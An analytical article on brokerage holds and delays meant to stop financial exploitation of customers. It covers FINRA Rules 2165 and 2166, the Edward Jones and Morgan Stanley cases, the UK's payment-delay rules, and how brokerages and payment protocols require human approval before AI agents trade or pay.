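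A customer who really is being exploited would have kept the investment if no one had interfered, so she would have suffered any fall in its price during the hold anyway. Price risk is therefore mostly a cost of false alarms. Only a justified hold spares the customer the tax on an unwanted sale, which came to $6,000 in Walter's case.

The tax is the same on Day 5 as on Day 145, but the price risk keeps growing, which is a reason to treat long holds on sales differently from short ones. If a firm is still unsure after a few weeks, it could offer to make the sale and hold only the proceeds, provided the customer confirms in private that she wants to sell. She would no longer risk a fall in the price, and the money would still be in her account if the firm's suspicion proved correct.

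## The Edward Jones account freeze and the cost of wrong decisions

A firm can make a mistake by holding a legitimate payment or by sending money to a thief. Mistaken holds rarely become public, but a possible example did in the summer of 2026. Larry Williams, an 86-year-old Edward Jones customer in Dallas, complained to The Dallas Morning News that the firm had frozen his $3 million account, and the paper's Watchdog columnist, Dave Lieber, wrote about it. *Edward Jones backs senior protection rules after $3 million account freeze* (Cohen, 2026) adds an interview with the firm. Frank on Fraud's blog post *An 86-Year-Old Asked Edward Jones for His Own $3 Million* (2026) retells more of the column.

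### What happened to Larry Williams

Williams, a retired IBM salesman who still runs a Sunday school class, had been a customer for two decades. He told his adviser he wanted money to help struggling relatives, pay the IRS $10,000, cover his monthly bills and save for emergencies.

By his account, branch staff suggested that his family might be taking advantage of him, that he might have fallen for a scam, and that the money might reach terrorist groups. He also said they "alluded to the fact that I'm 86 years old and probably have dementia." He offered to take a cognitive test and told them that how he spent his money was none of their business.

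An employee gave him a list of seven documents to prove his identity. He brought six, because the seventh wasn't available, and the firm then locked him out of the account. Frank on Fraud adds that the firm contacted one of his relatives but kept the money frozen.

Williams signed a privacy waiver so that Edward Jones could discuss his case. The firm replied that it "follows industry-required safeguards before disbursing funds to help protect clients." Mike Duff, its director of senior client protection, explained the firm's general policy to Cohen but declined to discuss Williams. After Lieber began asking questions, the firm approved a transfer to Merrill Lynch, which told Williams that about half of the account was on its way. No later report appears to cover the other half.

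| Point | Who says so | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the withdrawal | Williams | The total amount and the recipients |
| Remarks about dementia, relatives and terrorism | Williams | The firm's version of the conversations |
| Six of seven documents supplied | Williams | Which document was missing, and why it mattered |
| A hold under Rule 2165 | Cohen | When it began and what it covered |
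| Contact with a relative | Frank on Fraud | Whether this was his trusted contact |
| Exploitation by anyone | Nobody, publicly | The result of any internal review |

The last row matters most. Williams's story is plausible, but a man whose relatives were pressuring him might tell the same story, so we can't be confident that the freeze was a false alarm.

### How the freeze compares with Rule 2165

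The lockout is the hardest part of the story to reconcile with the rule. Even when a firm restricts a whole account, FINRA expects it to let legitimate payments through, and taxes and monthly bills are ordinary expenses. Scammers impersonate the IRS, so Edward Jones had good reason to ask for the tax notice, but it could then have paid the Treasury directly. However, Williams may have asked for one lump sum, and the firm would then have needed his help to separate the bills from the gifts.

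Of the suspicions he describes, only exploitation by relatives or by a scammer could justify a hold under Rule 2165. Dementia is not enough without a suspected exploiter, and terrorist financing falls under other laws. A request to help struggling relatives could come from generosity or from pressure, so staff were right to ask about it. They raised several different explanations, which suggests that they didn't yet have a specific belief, although they may have been working through a standard list of questions.

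The seven documents raise a similar doubt, because proof of identity would show that the customer was Larry Williams but not whether anyone was exploiting him. According to Cohen, the documents Edward Jones requests in exploitation cases include bills, powers of attorney, trust documents and statements about outside investments. These are much more useful because they show where the money is going or who has authority over it. Even so, a customer's failure to produce one of them is weak evidence that someone is stealing from him.

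Williams couldn't override the hold, so he had to persuade the firm or an outside authority to end it. A cognitive test would have addressed the suggestion that he had dementia, but it wouldn't have shown whether he was being scammed. The timing of the transfer suggests that the newspaper's questions helped him, though the firm may have finished its review at about the same time.

Edward Jones cited "industry-required safeguards," but holds under Rule 2165 are optional. Texas requires financial institutions to report suspected exploitation to the state, and Duff said that in many states the firm must report suspicions before it can validate them. If Edward Jones's suspicion met the standard for a hold, the firm should have reported it to the state, but whether it did is not public.

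### Age as a substitute for evidence

Williams's main complaint was that staff treated his age as a reason to "take control" of him. Duff told Cohen that age "wouldn't be the only factor" when the firm reviews a request. The other factors he listed were a dramatic change in withdrawals, signs of diminished capacity, a voice in the background of a call, and a new person who takes over an appointment.

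Under FINRA's rule, age makes a customer eligible for a hold but doesn't justify one. Williams has met the age condition for 21 years, and that doesn't help the firm judge any particular withdrawal.

Age could still affect how likely exploitation is. Older people are more likely to have dementia or to depend on a relative for care. But even if one in every hundred large requests from customers in their eighties were exploitative (an invented figure), a firm that placed holds based only on age would be wrong 99 times out of 100. A compliance officer could test a hold by imagining the same request from a 45-year-old. If nothing about it would then seem suspicious, the firm is probably relying on age.

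### The firm's interest in keeping the money

A hold also keeps assets at a firm that may be earning fees on them. Williams's fees are not public, but an assumed annual fee of 1 percent on a $3 million account would bring in $30,000 a year, or about $6,300 over the eleven weeks that a firm can hold money on its own authority. The firm would gain more if the customer gave up on moving the account and stayed.

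The senior staff who decide on holds probably face less of this conflict than the representative, whose pay may depend directly on the account, but they work for the same firm. They can also hold an account transfer, so the firm can decide whether a customer may leave for a competitor.

No public evidence shows that Edward Jones froze the account to keep the customer's business. The firm seems to have lost a customer of twenty years over the freeze, and most firms would expect to lose a customer who finds a hold insulting. The firm's conflict of interest is more worrying when a customer is too frail or isolated to move to another firm. An outside decision-maker would remove that conflict, but state agencies are often too slow to judge a payment in a day or two.

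Always allowing transfers to another regulated firm can be dangerous, even though that firm could place its own hold, as the experience of Barry Heitin, a 76-year-old retired lawyer in Virginia, shows. ABA Journal's *Lawyer thought he was working with feds when he lost retirement savings*, which summarizes reporting by The New York Times, describes how scammers persuaded him that he was helping the government catch thieves. When he tried to move his retirement and brokerage money, his bank adviser questioned the move and arranged a meeting. Before the meeting, the scammers, who knew the adviser's name, told Heitin that the adviser was on a watch list.

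Heitin couldn't withdraw the money from the bank, so the scammers told him to move his retirement account to another institution. He moved it, then transferred the money to bank accounts and bought gold, which he handed over. He lost about $740,000 and faced a $285,000 tax bill. His financial institution had no trusted contact on file for him.

It would be better for the first firm to warn the second. FINRA says federal privacy rules often allow this when a firm suspects exploitation. If Edward Jones still had concerns when it released Williams's account, it could have described them to Merrill Lynch and let him leave. The warning would need to separate facts from guesses, or an unfounded suspicion of dementia could follow a customer from firm to firm.

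### The withdrawals that Morgan Stanley allowed

The opposite mistake cost Marjorie Kessler, a widow in Florida, about $1.75 million. In the summer of 2023, when she was 75, scammers posing as customer support staff and government officials told her that criminals had used her identity in connection with child pornography. They said the government was about to freeze her assets, and that she could protect her savings by converting them into cash, gold and cryptocurrency to be deposited in a Treasury account.

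According to her legal claim, as reported in InvestmentNews' *Morgan Stanley loses $843,000 investor claim stemming from 'gold bar' scam* (2025), her adviser at Morgan Stanley let her withdraw $2.09 million in nine days. The money came from a line of credit and the sale of assets in a life insurance trust, and it went to a Wells Fargo account in her name. More than $1.6 million of it bought gold bars. UPS delivered the bars to her condominium, and she handed them to a courier at the gates. Another $100,000 went into cryptocurrency, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Morgan Stanley Ordered to Pay $843,000 to Senior Scam Victim* (2025).

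The scammers had coached Kessler on what to tell the adviser. Her lawyer, Lloyd Schwed, said she told the adviser she was buying two houses. She also asked the adviser to keep the withdrawals secret from her son, who, according to the claim, had taken part in every major decision about her investments for six years. Neither report mentions the adviser warning Kessler. Entrepreneur reported that her complaint also alleged the firm hadn't taken reasonable steps to set up a trusted contact.

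Kessler and Williams were both well over 65 and both asked for large sums, but Kessler's adviser could also see that she was suddenly borrowing, was in a great hurry and had asked to hide the money from the person she normally consulted. A call to her son might well have ended the scam. It would also have ignored the explicit wish of a customer whom nobody had described as impaired, which is why firms find such calls difficult even when the evidence is good.

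Morgan Stanley replied that the fraud "did not occur at Morgan Stanley," that Kessler had misstated the purpose of the transfers, and that she had authorized them to her own bank account. These points have some merit, because a transfer between a customer's own accounts usually looks safe. But this fraud works partly by getting customers to mislead their advisers. If a rehearsed lie always excused the firm, the firm would have little reason to question the customers who most need help.

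In February 2025, three FINRA arbitrators ordered Morgan Stanley to pay her $843,000, a little under half of what she had asked for. ThinkAdvisor reports that they found the firm negligent, but they published no reasoning. Schwed guessed that they had excused the firm for the first withdrawal and penalized it for the second. That distinction would make sense, because one large withdrawal for a house is much more believable than a second within days.

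### Liability for failing to act

Neither Rule 2165 nor Rule 4512 required Morgan Stanley to place a hold or call anyone. A customer can still argue that the firm was negligent because it had those powers and ignored obvious warnings. Katten's *Broker-Dealer Liability Risks in Elder Financial Exploitation Cases*, a law firm analysis, finds that this argument has done better before arbitrators than in court.

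Courts have generally required proof that the institution knew of the exploitation or reasonably suspected it. In *Arberman v. PNC Bank*, a federal appeals court in 2023 upheld the dismissal of a negligence claim by an elderly woman who had withdrawn more than $400,000 for fraudsters. The withdrawals were unusual, but the court held that she hadn't shown the bank knew or reasonably suspected what was happening. This gives firms a reason to ask fewer questions, because an employee who asks more may create the suspicion that makes the firm liable.

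Arbitrators have sometimes expected much more of firms. Katten describes an award against a firm that had trained its staff to detect elder abuse and whose adviser had urged the client to contact family or the police. Privacy rules at the time prevented the adviser from calling them directly. A court later vacated the award because one arbitrator had failed to disclose involvement in a similar matter.

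FINRA can also discipline brokerage staff who ignore clear evidence. It fined and suspended a representative who carried out a $50,000 transfer after the client's care facility told him she had advanced dementia and couldn't manage her affairs.

More claims are coming. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan must face claims over son's fleecing of elderly mom* (2025) reports that JPMorgan failed to block an arbitration claim by an 85-year-old widow, who says the company didn't stop her son from taking more than $8 million. But large awards are still rare. Consumers' Checkbook's *Money Stolen from Investment and Retirement Accounts Is Rarely Returned* notes that financial firms' terms and conditions disclaim responsibility for such losses.

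### How many holds would be correct

Better judgment by staff could prevent some mistakes of both kinds, but false alarms are hard to avoid because exploitation is probably rare among large requests. No regulator or firm publishes a false-alarm rate, so the figures below are invented.

Suppose customers make 100,000 large requests in a year, of which 500 are exploitative. The firm's review catches 300 of the 500, but it also wrongly stops 1 percent of the 99,500 legitimate requests, or 995. Only 300 of the 1,295 holds, about 23 percent, are correct, even though the firm lets 99 percent of legitimate requests through.

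In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are exploitative, *s* the share of those that the review catches, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly stops, then:

share of holds that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Case | Exploitative requests | Caught | Legitimate requests held | Correct holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 500 | 300 | 995 | 23% |
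| Rarer exploitation | 100 | 60 | 999 | 6% |
| Looser test | 500 | 400 | 2,985 | 12% |
| Stricter test | 500 | 200 | 199 | 50% |
| Starting test, followed by a call | 500 | 270 | 199 | 58% |

In the second row, the review is as accurate as before, but most of its holds are mistakes because fewer of the requests are exploitative. The looser test stops 3 percent of legitimate requests and 80 percent of exploitative ones. The stricter test stops 0.2 percent of legitimate requests and 40 percent of exploitative ones.

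The last row shows the results if the firm calls the customer or a trusted contact before placing a hold, and the call clears 80 percent of the flagged legitimate requests and 10 percent of the flagged exploitative ones. Compared with the starting example, the firm misses 30 more thefts, but 796 fewer customers face a mistaken hold. Real calls may work less well, especially when scammers have coached the customer.

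Rule 2165 sets no minimum probability for a reasonable belief. But if a firm knows that only 23 percent of the requests flagged in its review are exploitative, a flag alone seems a poor basis for believing that a particular customer is a victim. The flag is a good reason to ask her questions, and her answers could supply the facts that a hold requires.

#### When false alarms are worth it

A low share of correct holds can still be acceptable if mistaken holds do little harm. Suppose each correct hold saves a customer $100,000, which is optimistic because some victims find another way to send the money, as Heitin did. The holds in the starting example would then save $30 million, and customers as a group would benefit unless the average mistaken hold costs more than about $30,000.

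The looser test should be judged on what it adds. It catches another 100 thefts, saving $10 million, but stops another 1,990 legitimate requests, or about 20 for each extra theft prevented. The change is worthwhile only if the average false alarm costs less than about $5,000. A two-day delay will usually cost far less than that, but a lost house purchase or eleven weeks without access to savings could easily cost more.

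The firm's calculation is different because it doesn't bear most of the customer's costs. Suppose a mistaken hold costs the firm $500 in staff time and lost business, while a missed theft costs it an average of $20,000 in claims. The looser test would then save the firm $2 million in claims and add about $1 million in costs from mistaken holds. If each mistaken hold cost the customer $6,000, customers would lose nearly $12 million from the extra holds and gain only $10 million from the extra thefts prevented. The firm would still have a financial incentive to adopt the looser test, and larger awards like Kessler's would strengthen that incentive unless firms also had to pay for careless holds.

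## FINRA's proposed Rule 2166: a short delay for customers of any age

If Ruth were 58 and in good health, Rule 2165 would not protect a firm that held her $40,000 wire to Martin, the man she had met online. FINRA's proposed Rule 2166 would create a safe harbor for a delay of up to 10 business days when a firm reasonably believes that a customer aged 18 or over is the target of fraud.

People under 60 accounted for 64 percent of the fraud reported to the FTC in 2024, according to FINRA, so Rule 2165 leaves out most of the people who report fraud. FINRA considered extending that rule to everyone, as some commenters wanted. It chose a separate, shorter delay because the long holds under Rule 2165 give Adult Protective Services (APS) time to investigate, and there is often no equivalent agency for younger victims.

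The SEC does not appear to have decided on the proposal yet. Comments closed on September 30, according to FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026). The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page lists ten releases from October 15 to November 23, none about Rule 2166. The SEC's *Notice of Designation of a Longer Period for Commission Action* (2026) explains that the SEC has 45 days from publication to act on a filing and can extend this to 90. If the SEC published this filing three weeks before the comment deadline, as it usually does, the 90 days end around December 8. It could approve or reject the rule, or open proceedings for a longer review, as it did in November with FINRA's proposal on arbitration.

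### What a firm could do

FINRA published a draft in January 2026 that limited the delay to five business days. Apart from the ten-day limit, the conditions described here come from that draft.

The firm must reasonably believe that a third party is deceiving the customer, and that a request to move money or trade securities is based on false information. This is narrower than Rule 2165's definition of financial exploitation. If a man bullies his 60-year-old mother into paying him but never lies to her, the proposed rule would probably not apply.

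The rule would cover identity theft and account takeover. One call to the customer can settle such a case, because she will say that she didn't request the wire transfer. The firm must make sure it reaches the right person, since a thief who controls the account may have changed the phone number. Ruth's case is harder because she did give the order and will confirm it.

| | Rule 2165 today | Proposed Rule 2166 |
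|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Aged 65 or over, or impaired | Any adult |
| What the firm must believe | Someone is exploiting the customer, by deception, pressure or misuse of authority | A third party is targeting the customer with a deceptive scheme |
| Deadline for notice | 2 business days | 2 business days |
| Longest pause on the firm's own decision | 55 business days | 10 business days |
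| Report to an authority | Required to go past Day 25 | Not required |

Suppose Ruth is 58 and orders the wire on a Monday, and a compliance officer delays it that afternoon. By Wednesday the firm must notify Ruth, anyone else authorized on the account and her trusted contact, Claire. It must give the reason for the delay and explain how to reach the firm with questions. It can notify them by phone, and the same exceptions apply as under Rule 2165. The delay expires on the Monday two weeks after it began, unless a regulator, another agency or a court ends or extends it.

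The firm must keep much the same records as for a hold, plus any information it gave Ruth in connection with the delay. So an examiner could check whether the firm explained the suspected scam to her during the two weeks or simply waited.

Firms would need written procedures and trained staff, as they do for holds. FINRA would also let employees in specialized senior-protection or fraud-prevention roles make decisions about both delays and holds. It had earlier turned down a similar request from SIFMA. The change seems sensible for a ten-day delay, because a fraud specialist will often recognize a scam faster than a branch supervisor.

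Like Rule 2165, Rule 2166 would be optional for firms, and its safe harbor would cover only the same three FINRA rules. The state laws that protect firms from lawsuits over holds mostly concern older and vulnerable adults. A firm that mistakenly delayed a 45-year-old's house deposit would therefore usually lack that protection, which may discourage firms from using Rule 2166 for the customers it would newly cover. FINRA acknowledges that a firm could also face complaints and legal action for not delaying a transaction, but says this risk exists with or without the rule.

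### Why five days became ten

FINRA had already considered a ten-day limit in January. It recognized that the longer limit would give firms more time to investigate, reach the customer and perhaps arrange a meeting in person. It proposed five days because it was concerned about the possible cost to the customer's investments and about the customer's autonomy, and it asked for comments on the length. Mondaq's *FINRA Board of Governors Approves Three Rule Proposals to Strengthen Investor Protections* still describes a five-day delay, so the change may have come late.

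According to InvestmentNews, firms and advocacy groups wanted more time. The Financial Services Institute asked for seven to ten business days. In its August filing, FINRA defends the longer limit with the same argument about reaching the customer that it had found insufficient in January. InvestmentNews mentions no new data on how long firms need, although FINRA had asked commenters for evidence.

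Still, the practical argument for a longer delay is fairly strong. If the firm gives notice at the end of the second day, a five-day delay leaves three days for a conversation, while a ten-day one leaves eight. Ruth may be traveling or may ignore calls from numbers she doesn't recognize. FINRA warns that a mailed letter may be too slow for a five-day delay.

The extra week also harms customers when the firm is wrong. A customer who is due to close on a house in eight days could still pay on time after a five-day delay, but not after a ten-day one. The price risk on a delayed sale is about 40 percent higher over ten trading days than over five.

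Other comments concerned the conditions for a delay more than its length. NASAA supported FINRA's proposals but asked for guidance on what counts as a reasonable belief, clear requirements for supervising delays, and detailed, timely notices. The guidance matters more under Rule 2166 than under Rule 2165 because any adult's request could qualify. Prompt notice also matters more, because a customer who isn't notified until the second day has already lost a fifth of the time to respond.

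The American Securities Association wanted firms to be able to intervene when they see "red flags," without "months-long freezes, account holds, or intrusive data collection" for customers who have done nothing wrong. Its objection to months-long freezes applies to the longer holds that FINRA proposes for specified adults. Its objection to data collection could apply to a ten-day delay if a firm used the delay to demand bank statements and proof of a relationship before releasing the money.

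### Whether a pause helps

FINRA hopes the delay will let a firm speak to the customer away from the scammer's influence and persuade her to drop the request. It cites the FBI's "Take A Beat" campaign, which urges people to stop and assess the situation when they are pressured to act quickly. The campaign assumes, without testing, that people judge better after a pause.

For experimental support, FINRA quotes *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, a 2018 paper by Katharina Kircanski and colleagues. The psychologists induced strong positive or negative emotions in participants, then measured their willingness to buy falsely advertised items. Among people who showed the intended emotion, both positive and negative arousal significantly increased the stated intention to buy.

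This result fits what scammers do, since a romance scam relies on affection and a fake arrest warrant relies on fear. But it covers only participants who felt the intended emotion, and they may also be easier to persuade in general. Participants also only said they would buy a product, which is very different from wiring $40,000 to someone they love.

FINRA's other main source is a survey by Marguerite DeLiema, Yiting Li and Gary Mottola, *Correlates of Responding to and Becoming Victimized by Fraud* (2023). They studied 1,375 American and Canadian consumers who had reported a scam to a complaint organization, and divided the scams into false opportunities, threats, fraudulent purchases and phishing. In nearly all of these categories, people who knew about the fraud before encountering it were less likely to fall for it.

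This was a survey, so people who knew about scams may have been more cautious in other ways. The respondents also knew about scams before they encountered one, whereas a brokerage firm would be explaining romance scams to Ruth after four months of messages from Martin. She might recognize the pattern, or decide that it doesn't apply to him.

As FINRA describes them, neither study tested a delay. FINRA also suggests that firms could prevent losses by giving customers relevant information within five business days. It cites Craig Honick and colleagues' *Exposed to Scams* (2021) here but doesn't report any of its results.

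The two studies also support different kinds of delay. If the customer is acting on a burst of fear or excitement, a few hours might be enough for it to fade. If the customer needs to learn how the scam works, a good conversation matters more than a long wait. Neither study gives a reason to prefer ten days to five, so the case for ten depends on how long firms take to reach people and check their stories.

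A delay also gives the scammer more time. The firm has to tell Ruth that it suspects fraud, and she may tell Martin, who can send her forged customs papers or coach her for the next call. The scammers who targeted Barry Heitin used the time before he met his bank adviser to discredit the adviser. A firm should therefore try to speak to the customer in the first day or two, ideally in person, and use the rest of the delay only if needed.

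Scammers can also tell the customer to move the money through another institution. The firm could often warn that institution, as it can when it suspects exploitation, but FINRA says the firm should take care that it isn't talking to a scammer posing as bank staff.

A delay can sometimes prevent a loss even if the customer never doubts the investment. For example, if the price of a "ramp and dump" stock collapses while the firm is delaying her purchase, she keeps the money she would have spent on it.

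### The objection to stopping a competent adult

Rule 2166 would let a firm briefly delay a healthy 40-year-old's access to her own money. Yon (2026), writing as an individual investor in *Comments on Regulatory Notice 26-02 (Proposed Rule Revisions)*, supports fraud protection but fears that firms will use the rule for "unjustified interference." He wants clear and transparent standards for any delay.

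FINRA replies that the delay is short and aims to inform the customer, who can still go ahead afterwards. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) offers a good philosophical argument for this, using the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks a passerby may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Similarly, Ruth wants to help a real engineer called Martin, and if no such person exists, stopping the wire doesn't frustrate that wish.

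But Mill's argument supports a shorter delay than FINRA proposes. He thought when the danger is uncertain, others should warn the man and then let him decide. A brokerage firm can usually warn Ruth within a day or two. Suppose she comes to the branch alone on Wednesday, listens to an explanation of romance scams and still wants to send the money. The firm may hold the wire until the second Monday if it still reasonably believes Martin is a fraud, but it can no longer justify the delay by the need to warn her.

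The best reason to continue the hold is that victims sometimes need several days to absorb a warning, or to talk to someone like Claire. That is plausible, but the research hasn't tested it. A reasonable compromise would be to release the money once the customer has confirmed the order in private, after a full explanation, unless the firm has found strong new evidence. This would preserve most of the protection for people who haven't yet had a proper conversation.

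The customer also has only partial control over the final decision. A firm that still refuses to pay after the ten days loses the safe harbor, but FINRA's January notice doesn't cover whether it could start a new delay if Ruth placed the same order again. An authority can also extend the delay beyond ten days.

If the customer is 65 or older, the firm can choose either rule, and Rule 2165 allows a much longer hold. The firm can also use Rule 2165 for a younger customer with a temporary impairment, such as an illness or an addiction. A firm that has failed to persuade Ruth might be tempted to treat her stubbornness as a sign of impairment, so examiners should look closely at cases where a short delay turned into a long hold.

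### Delays that firms already impose by contract

Some firms' account agreements already let them delay a suspicious request without Rule 2166. FINRA says that these contractual fraud holds sometimes last more than five business days, and that the new rule would not restrict them. SIFMA wants the rule itself to say that firms may rely on contracts or other means instead of the safe harbor.

This weakens the argument that the delay is short. A firm could rely on Rule 2166 for ten days and then on its contract for another twenty. The customer has formally agreed to this, but few people read an account agreement with a future dispute over a wire in mind.

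FINRA points to SEC staff guidance that brokers need not accept an order if they consider the legal or compliance risks unacceptable. That guidance concerned trading in low-priced securities, and it makes more sense for purchases than for withdrawals. A customer whose firm declines to buy a stock can take her cash to another firm, but she can't do that if the firm won't release the cash. FINRA could continue to allow contractual holds but require firms to give notice of each hold within two days and keep a record of it.

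Those records would also be the easiest way to find out whether delays work. Firms that place holds by contract could report how many customers withdrew their requests and on which day. If nearly all of those withdrawals came within three days, a ten-day limit would be hard to justify. The firms would also need to ask customers why they withdrew, because some would have dropped legitimate requests out of frustration.

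### The UK's four-day limit

The UK already lets banks and other payment firms delay suspicious payments by customers of any age. Under the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, in force since October 30, 2024, a firm may delay such a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. Domestic payments must normally arrive by the end of the next business day, so the firm gains up to three extra business days.

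The firm must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer, and it must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. It may delay the payment only as long as it needs to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police, and decide whether to pay. This is much closer to Mill's position than a fixed ten-day delay, because the firm must use the time to make inquiries.

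A UK firm must also cover any interest or charges that the customer incurs because of the delay. FINRA describes no such duty in Rule 2166. The UK rule would not compensate someone for losing a house, but it makes the firm pay part of the cost of a false alarm.

UK firms also have a stronger reason to catch fraud. Since October 7, 2024, they have had to reimburse most victims tricked into sending a domestic bank payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. A US brokerage firm usually pays a deceived customer only if she wins a claim against it.

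The two UK measures began about three weeks apart, so a fall in fraud losses since then would not show that the delays caused it. Comparing banks that delay many payments with banks that delay few would not show this either, because the banks that delay more may be better at detecting fraud. A more useful test would track delayed payments and record how many customers canceled, how many went ahead, and how many of those who went ahead later reported a scam.

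## How AI agents are stopped for approval before they move money

In 2026, seven US brokerage firms began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. The agent can read the customer's positions and prepare trades from plain-language instructions, and at some firms it can also place them. Many of these systems make the agent wait until a person approves the order. They usually require approval for every action of a certain kind, such as any trade, whereas a firm places a temporary hold when it suspects exploitation.

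The connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications such as ChatGPT and Claude work with outside services. Inskip (2026) compared the seven firms in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, written for StockBrokers.com, a commercial comparison site. All seven had changed their systems since July, so the table shows how they worked on November 2.

| Firm | Does a person approve each order? | Other limits |
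|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | Yes, unless the customer qualifies for autonomous trading | Access to one account |
| TradeStation | Yes | The account's existing trading permissions |
| Webull | Yes on the connection Webull hosts, no on tools that run on the customer's computer | Optional caps on order size and a list of permitted investments |
| Robinhood | Optional, and off by default for outside agents | A separate account for the agent's trades |
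| Moomoo | Optional | No separate account |
| Public | No, though customers approve an automated strategy once before it starts | An optional separate account |
| tastytrade | No, but software checks each order first | A default cap of $50,000 on the buying power an order uses |

Inskip included only connections that don't let the agent withdraw or transfer money. These agents can carry out transactions but not disbursements, which rules out the simplest kind of theft. Public may be a partial exception, because its terms for automated strategies list money transfers among the actions an agent can take. Agents that can't move money out can still lose much of an account through bad trades.

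### A stock sale at Interactive Brokers

Suppose Elena, a 45-year-old customer, connects Claude to her account at Interactive Brokers. She logs in on the firm's own screen and authorizes access to one account, so the AI company never receives her password. She then asks Claude to halve any holding whose price has been very volatile, a request that closely follows one of the firm's suggestions.

The agent finds one such stock, worth $20,000, and drafts an instruction to sell $10,000 of it. The draft appears in Elena's brokerage account under a tab called "AI Instructions." She can reject it, or open it as an ordinary order, change the details and submit it herself. The firm requires this review for every draft, whatever the size of the trade. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* also makes her responsible for checking that the draft matches what she wants.

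If Elena does nothing, the draft expires after seven days and the firm sells nothing. This default protects her from the agent's mistakes, but it leaves her holding more of the stock than she wanted. If the stock's annual volatility is 60 percent, one standard deviation of its price change over five trading days is about 8 percent, or $800 on a $10,000 sale. If she approves the draft on the last day, its price may be out of date, so she should check it again before submitting.

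Inskip's test shows how hard it can be to review a draft. She told Claude that she expected an oil fund to reach $140 within two weeks and asked for an options trade based on that view. Claude chose the later of two expiry dates, partly because it offered "an extra week of time for the same cost." Inskip calculated that if the fund reached $140 on August 13, the trade would be worth about $6.30 a share with the later date and $8.30 with the earlier one. An options contract normally covers 100 shares, so the difference would be about $200 per contract.

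Inskip has 15 years of experience in brokerage and trading strategy. A less experienced customer could have confirmed the fund, quantity and price and still missed the mistake, because the order was valid and the error was in the agent's reasoning. This was only one trade, so it is weak evidence of how often such mistakes occur.

#### When the agent no longer has to wait

On October 21, Interactive Brokers introduced Autonomous Trading, which lets an agent submit orders without the customer approving each one. The agent trades in a separate part of the account, which the customer funds with cash up to limits set by the firm. The agent can't borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks, and its orders expire at the end of the day. These rules limit the size and type of mistakes the agent can make, while the standard system relies on the customer to notice mistakes when approving each order.

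To qualify, the customer must first approve at least ten trades drafted by the agent, each worth $100 or more, over two weeks. These approvals give her some practice, but they are weak evidence that the agent is reliable. An agent whose drafts were bad one time in ten would still have about a 35 percent chance of producing ten good ones in a row. A customer who doesn't look closely could also qualify by approving bad trades.

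Elena can later withdraw the agent's access, but this doesn't cancel orders that are still waiting or only partly filled. She has to find and cancel those herself.

### A purchase with Robinhood's card for agents

Robinhood lets an agent buy goods as well as investments. Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* describes a virtual card that the customer creates for the agent. The agent finds the product and reaches the checkout on its own, then gets the card number from Robinhood to pay.

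When Elena sets up the card, she can choose to approve every purchase. If the agent tries to buy a $90 office chair, Robinhood notifies her and asks her to approve it in its banking app. In its May launch statement, Robinhood (2026) describes this as approving each purchase "before it goes through," so the purchase should fail if she never answers. Robinhood's instructions for the card don't give a deadline for answering or explain what the agent is told.

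If Elena turns approvals off, she must set a monthly limit. A $500 limit would prevent a $5,000 mistake, but the agent could still order five of the $90 chairs by mistake, for $450, without asking her. She can also approve each purchase until she trusts the agent, then switch to a low limit. Either way, Robinhood holds her responsible for what the agent buys.

For trades, Robinhood relies mainly on a separate account. If Elena puts $2,000 into it, her agent can trade only with that money, even if it makes a mistake. But the agent can still read the balances, positions and order history of all her Robinhood accounts, so the separation protects her savings much better than her privacy.

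Robinhood has also added an option that lets customers approve each trade, which its *Put institutional power to work* advertises as "turned on by default." According to Inskip, the option is on by default for the agents built into Robinhood's app but not for outside agents such as Claude, for which it is still rolling out. A customer who reads the advertisement and then connects an outside agent could easily assume that Robinhood will ask her before each trade.

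### A purchase while the user is away

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a technical standard that merchants, payment companies and AI developers can use. It is built on "mandates," digital records of what the user has agreed to. The user signs a mandate cryptographically, which lets the companies confirm that she approved it and detect any later changes.

If the user is present, she can approve the final purchase. PayPal explains that the merchant signs the cart to guarantee that it will supply the contents, and the user signs to approve the cart. She therefore sees the exact items and price before she pays.

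The case is more difficult when the user has left the app. Suppose Elena wants hiking boots in her size for no more than $150. She signs a mandate for the purchase and another for the payment, then closes the app. The agent puts together a cart with a merchant, which signs the checkout and asks for a suitable mandate. Under AP2, the agent selects a mandate whose conditions fit the checkout and uses it to pay.

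Nobody has to answer a prompt at that point, because Elena consented in advance. If the boots cost $160, her mandate doesn't cover them and the agent should be unable to use it to pay. If they cost $149, the payment can go ahead even if another shop sells them for $90. The mandate would prove that Elena agreed to the price limit, but she might reasonably feel that the agent did a poor job.

The companies can use the mandates and receipts as evidence if Elena later disputes the payment. This should help her if the agent exceeded its limits. It will help her less if the purchase was within the limits but wasn't what she meant, since her signature would then support the merchant's case. Elena can protect herself by writing narrower conditions, but if they are too narrow, the agent may find nothing to buy.

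An early version of AP2 also let the user or the merchant demand an additional check, called a "step-up challenge," before payment. These challenges could be useful for unusual purchases, because the merchant may notice something the user didn't anticipate when she signed the mandate. But a challenge that Elena had to answer would delay the purchase until she returned.

Card networks are developing similar systems. The Universal Commerce Protocol Blog reports that Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, and that Visa has connected its agent payments to ChatGPT. In May 2026, the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardized passkeys, announced that it had received both AP2 and Verifiable Intent. A common standard would let merchants check an agent's authority the same way, whichever company built the agent.

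### Who runs the check

An approval prompt comes from the agent's own software. In the Claude desktop application, for example, Elena can set each action that affects her Interactive Brokers account to run automatically, require her permission each time, or never run. She can conveniently answer a prompt without leaving the conversation. But if she has set an action to run automatically, she won't get a prompt, even for an unusual order.

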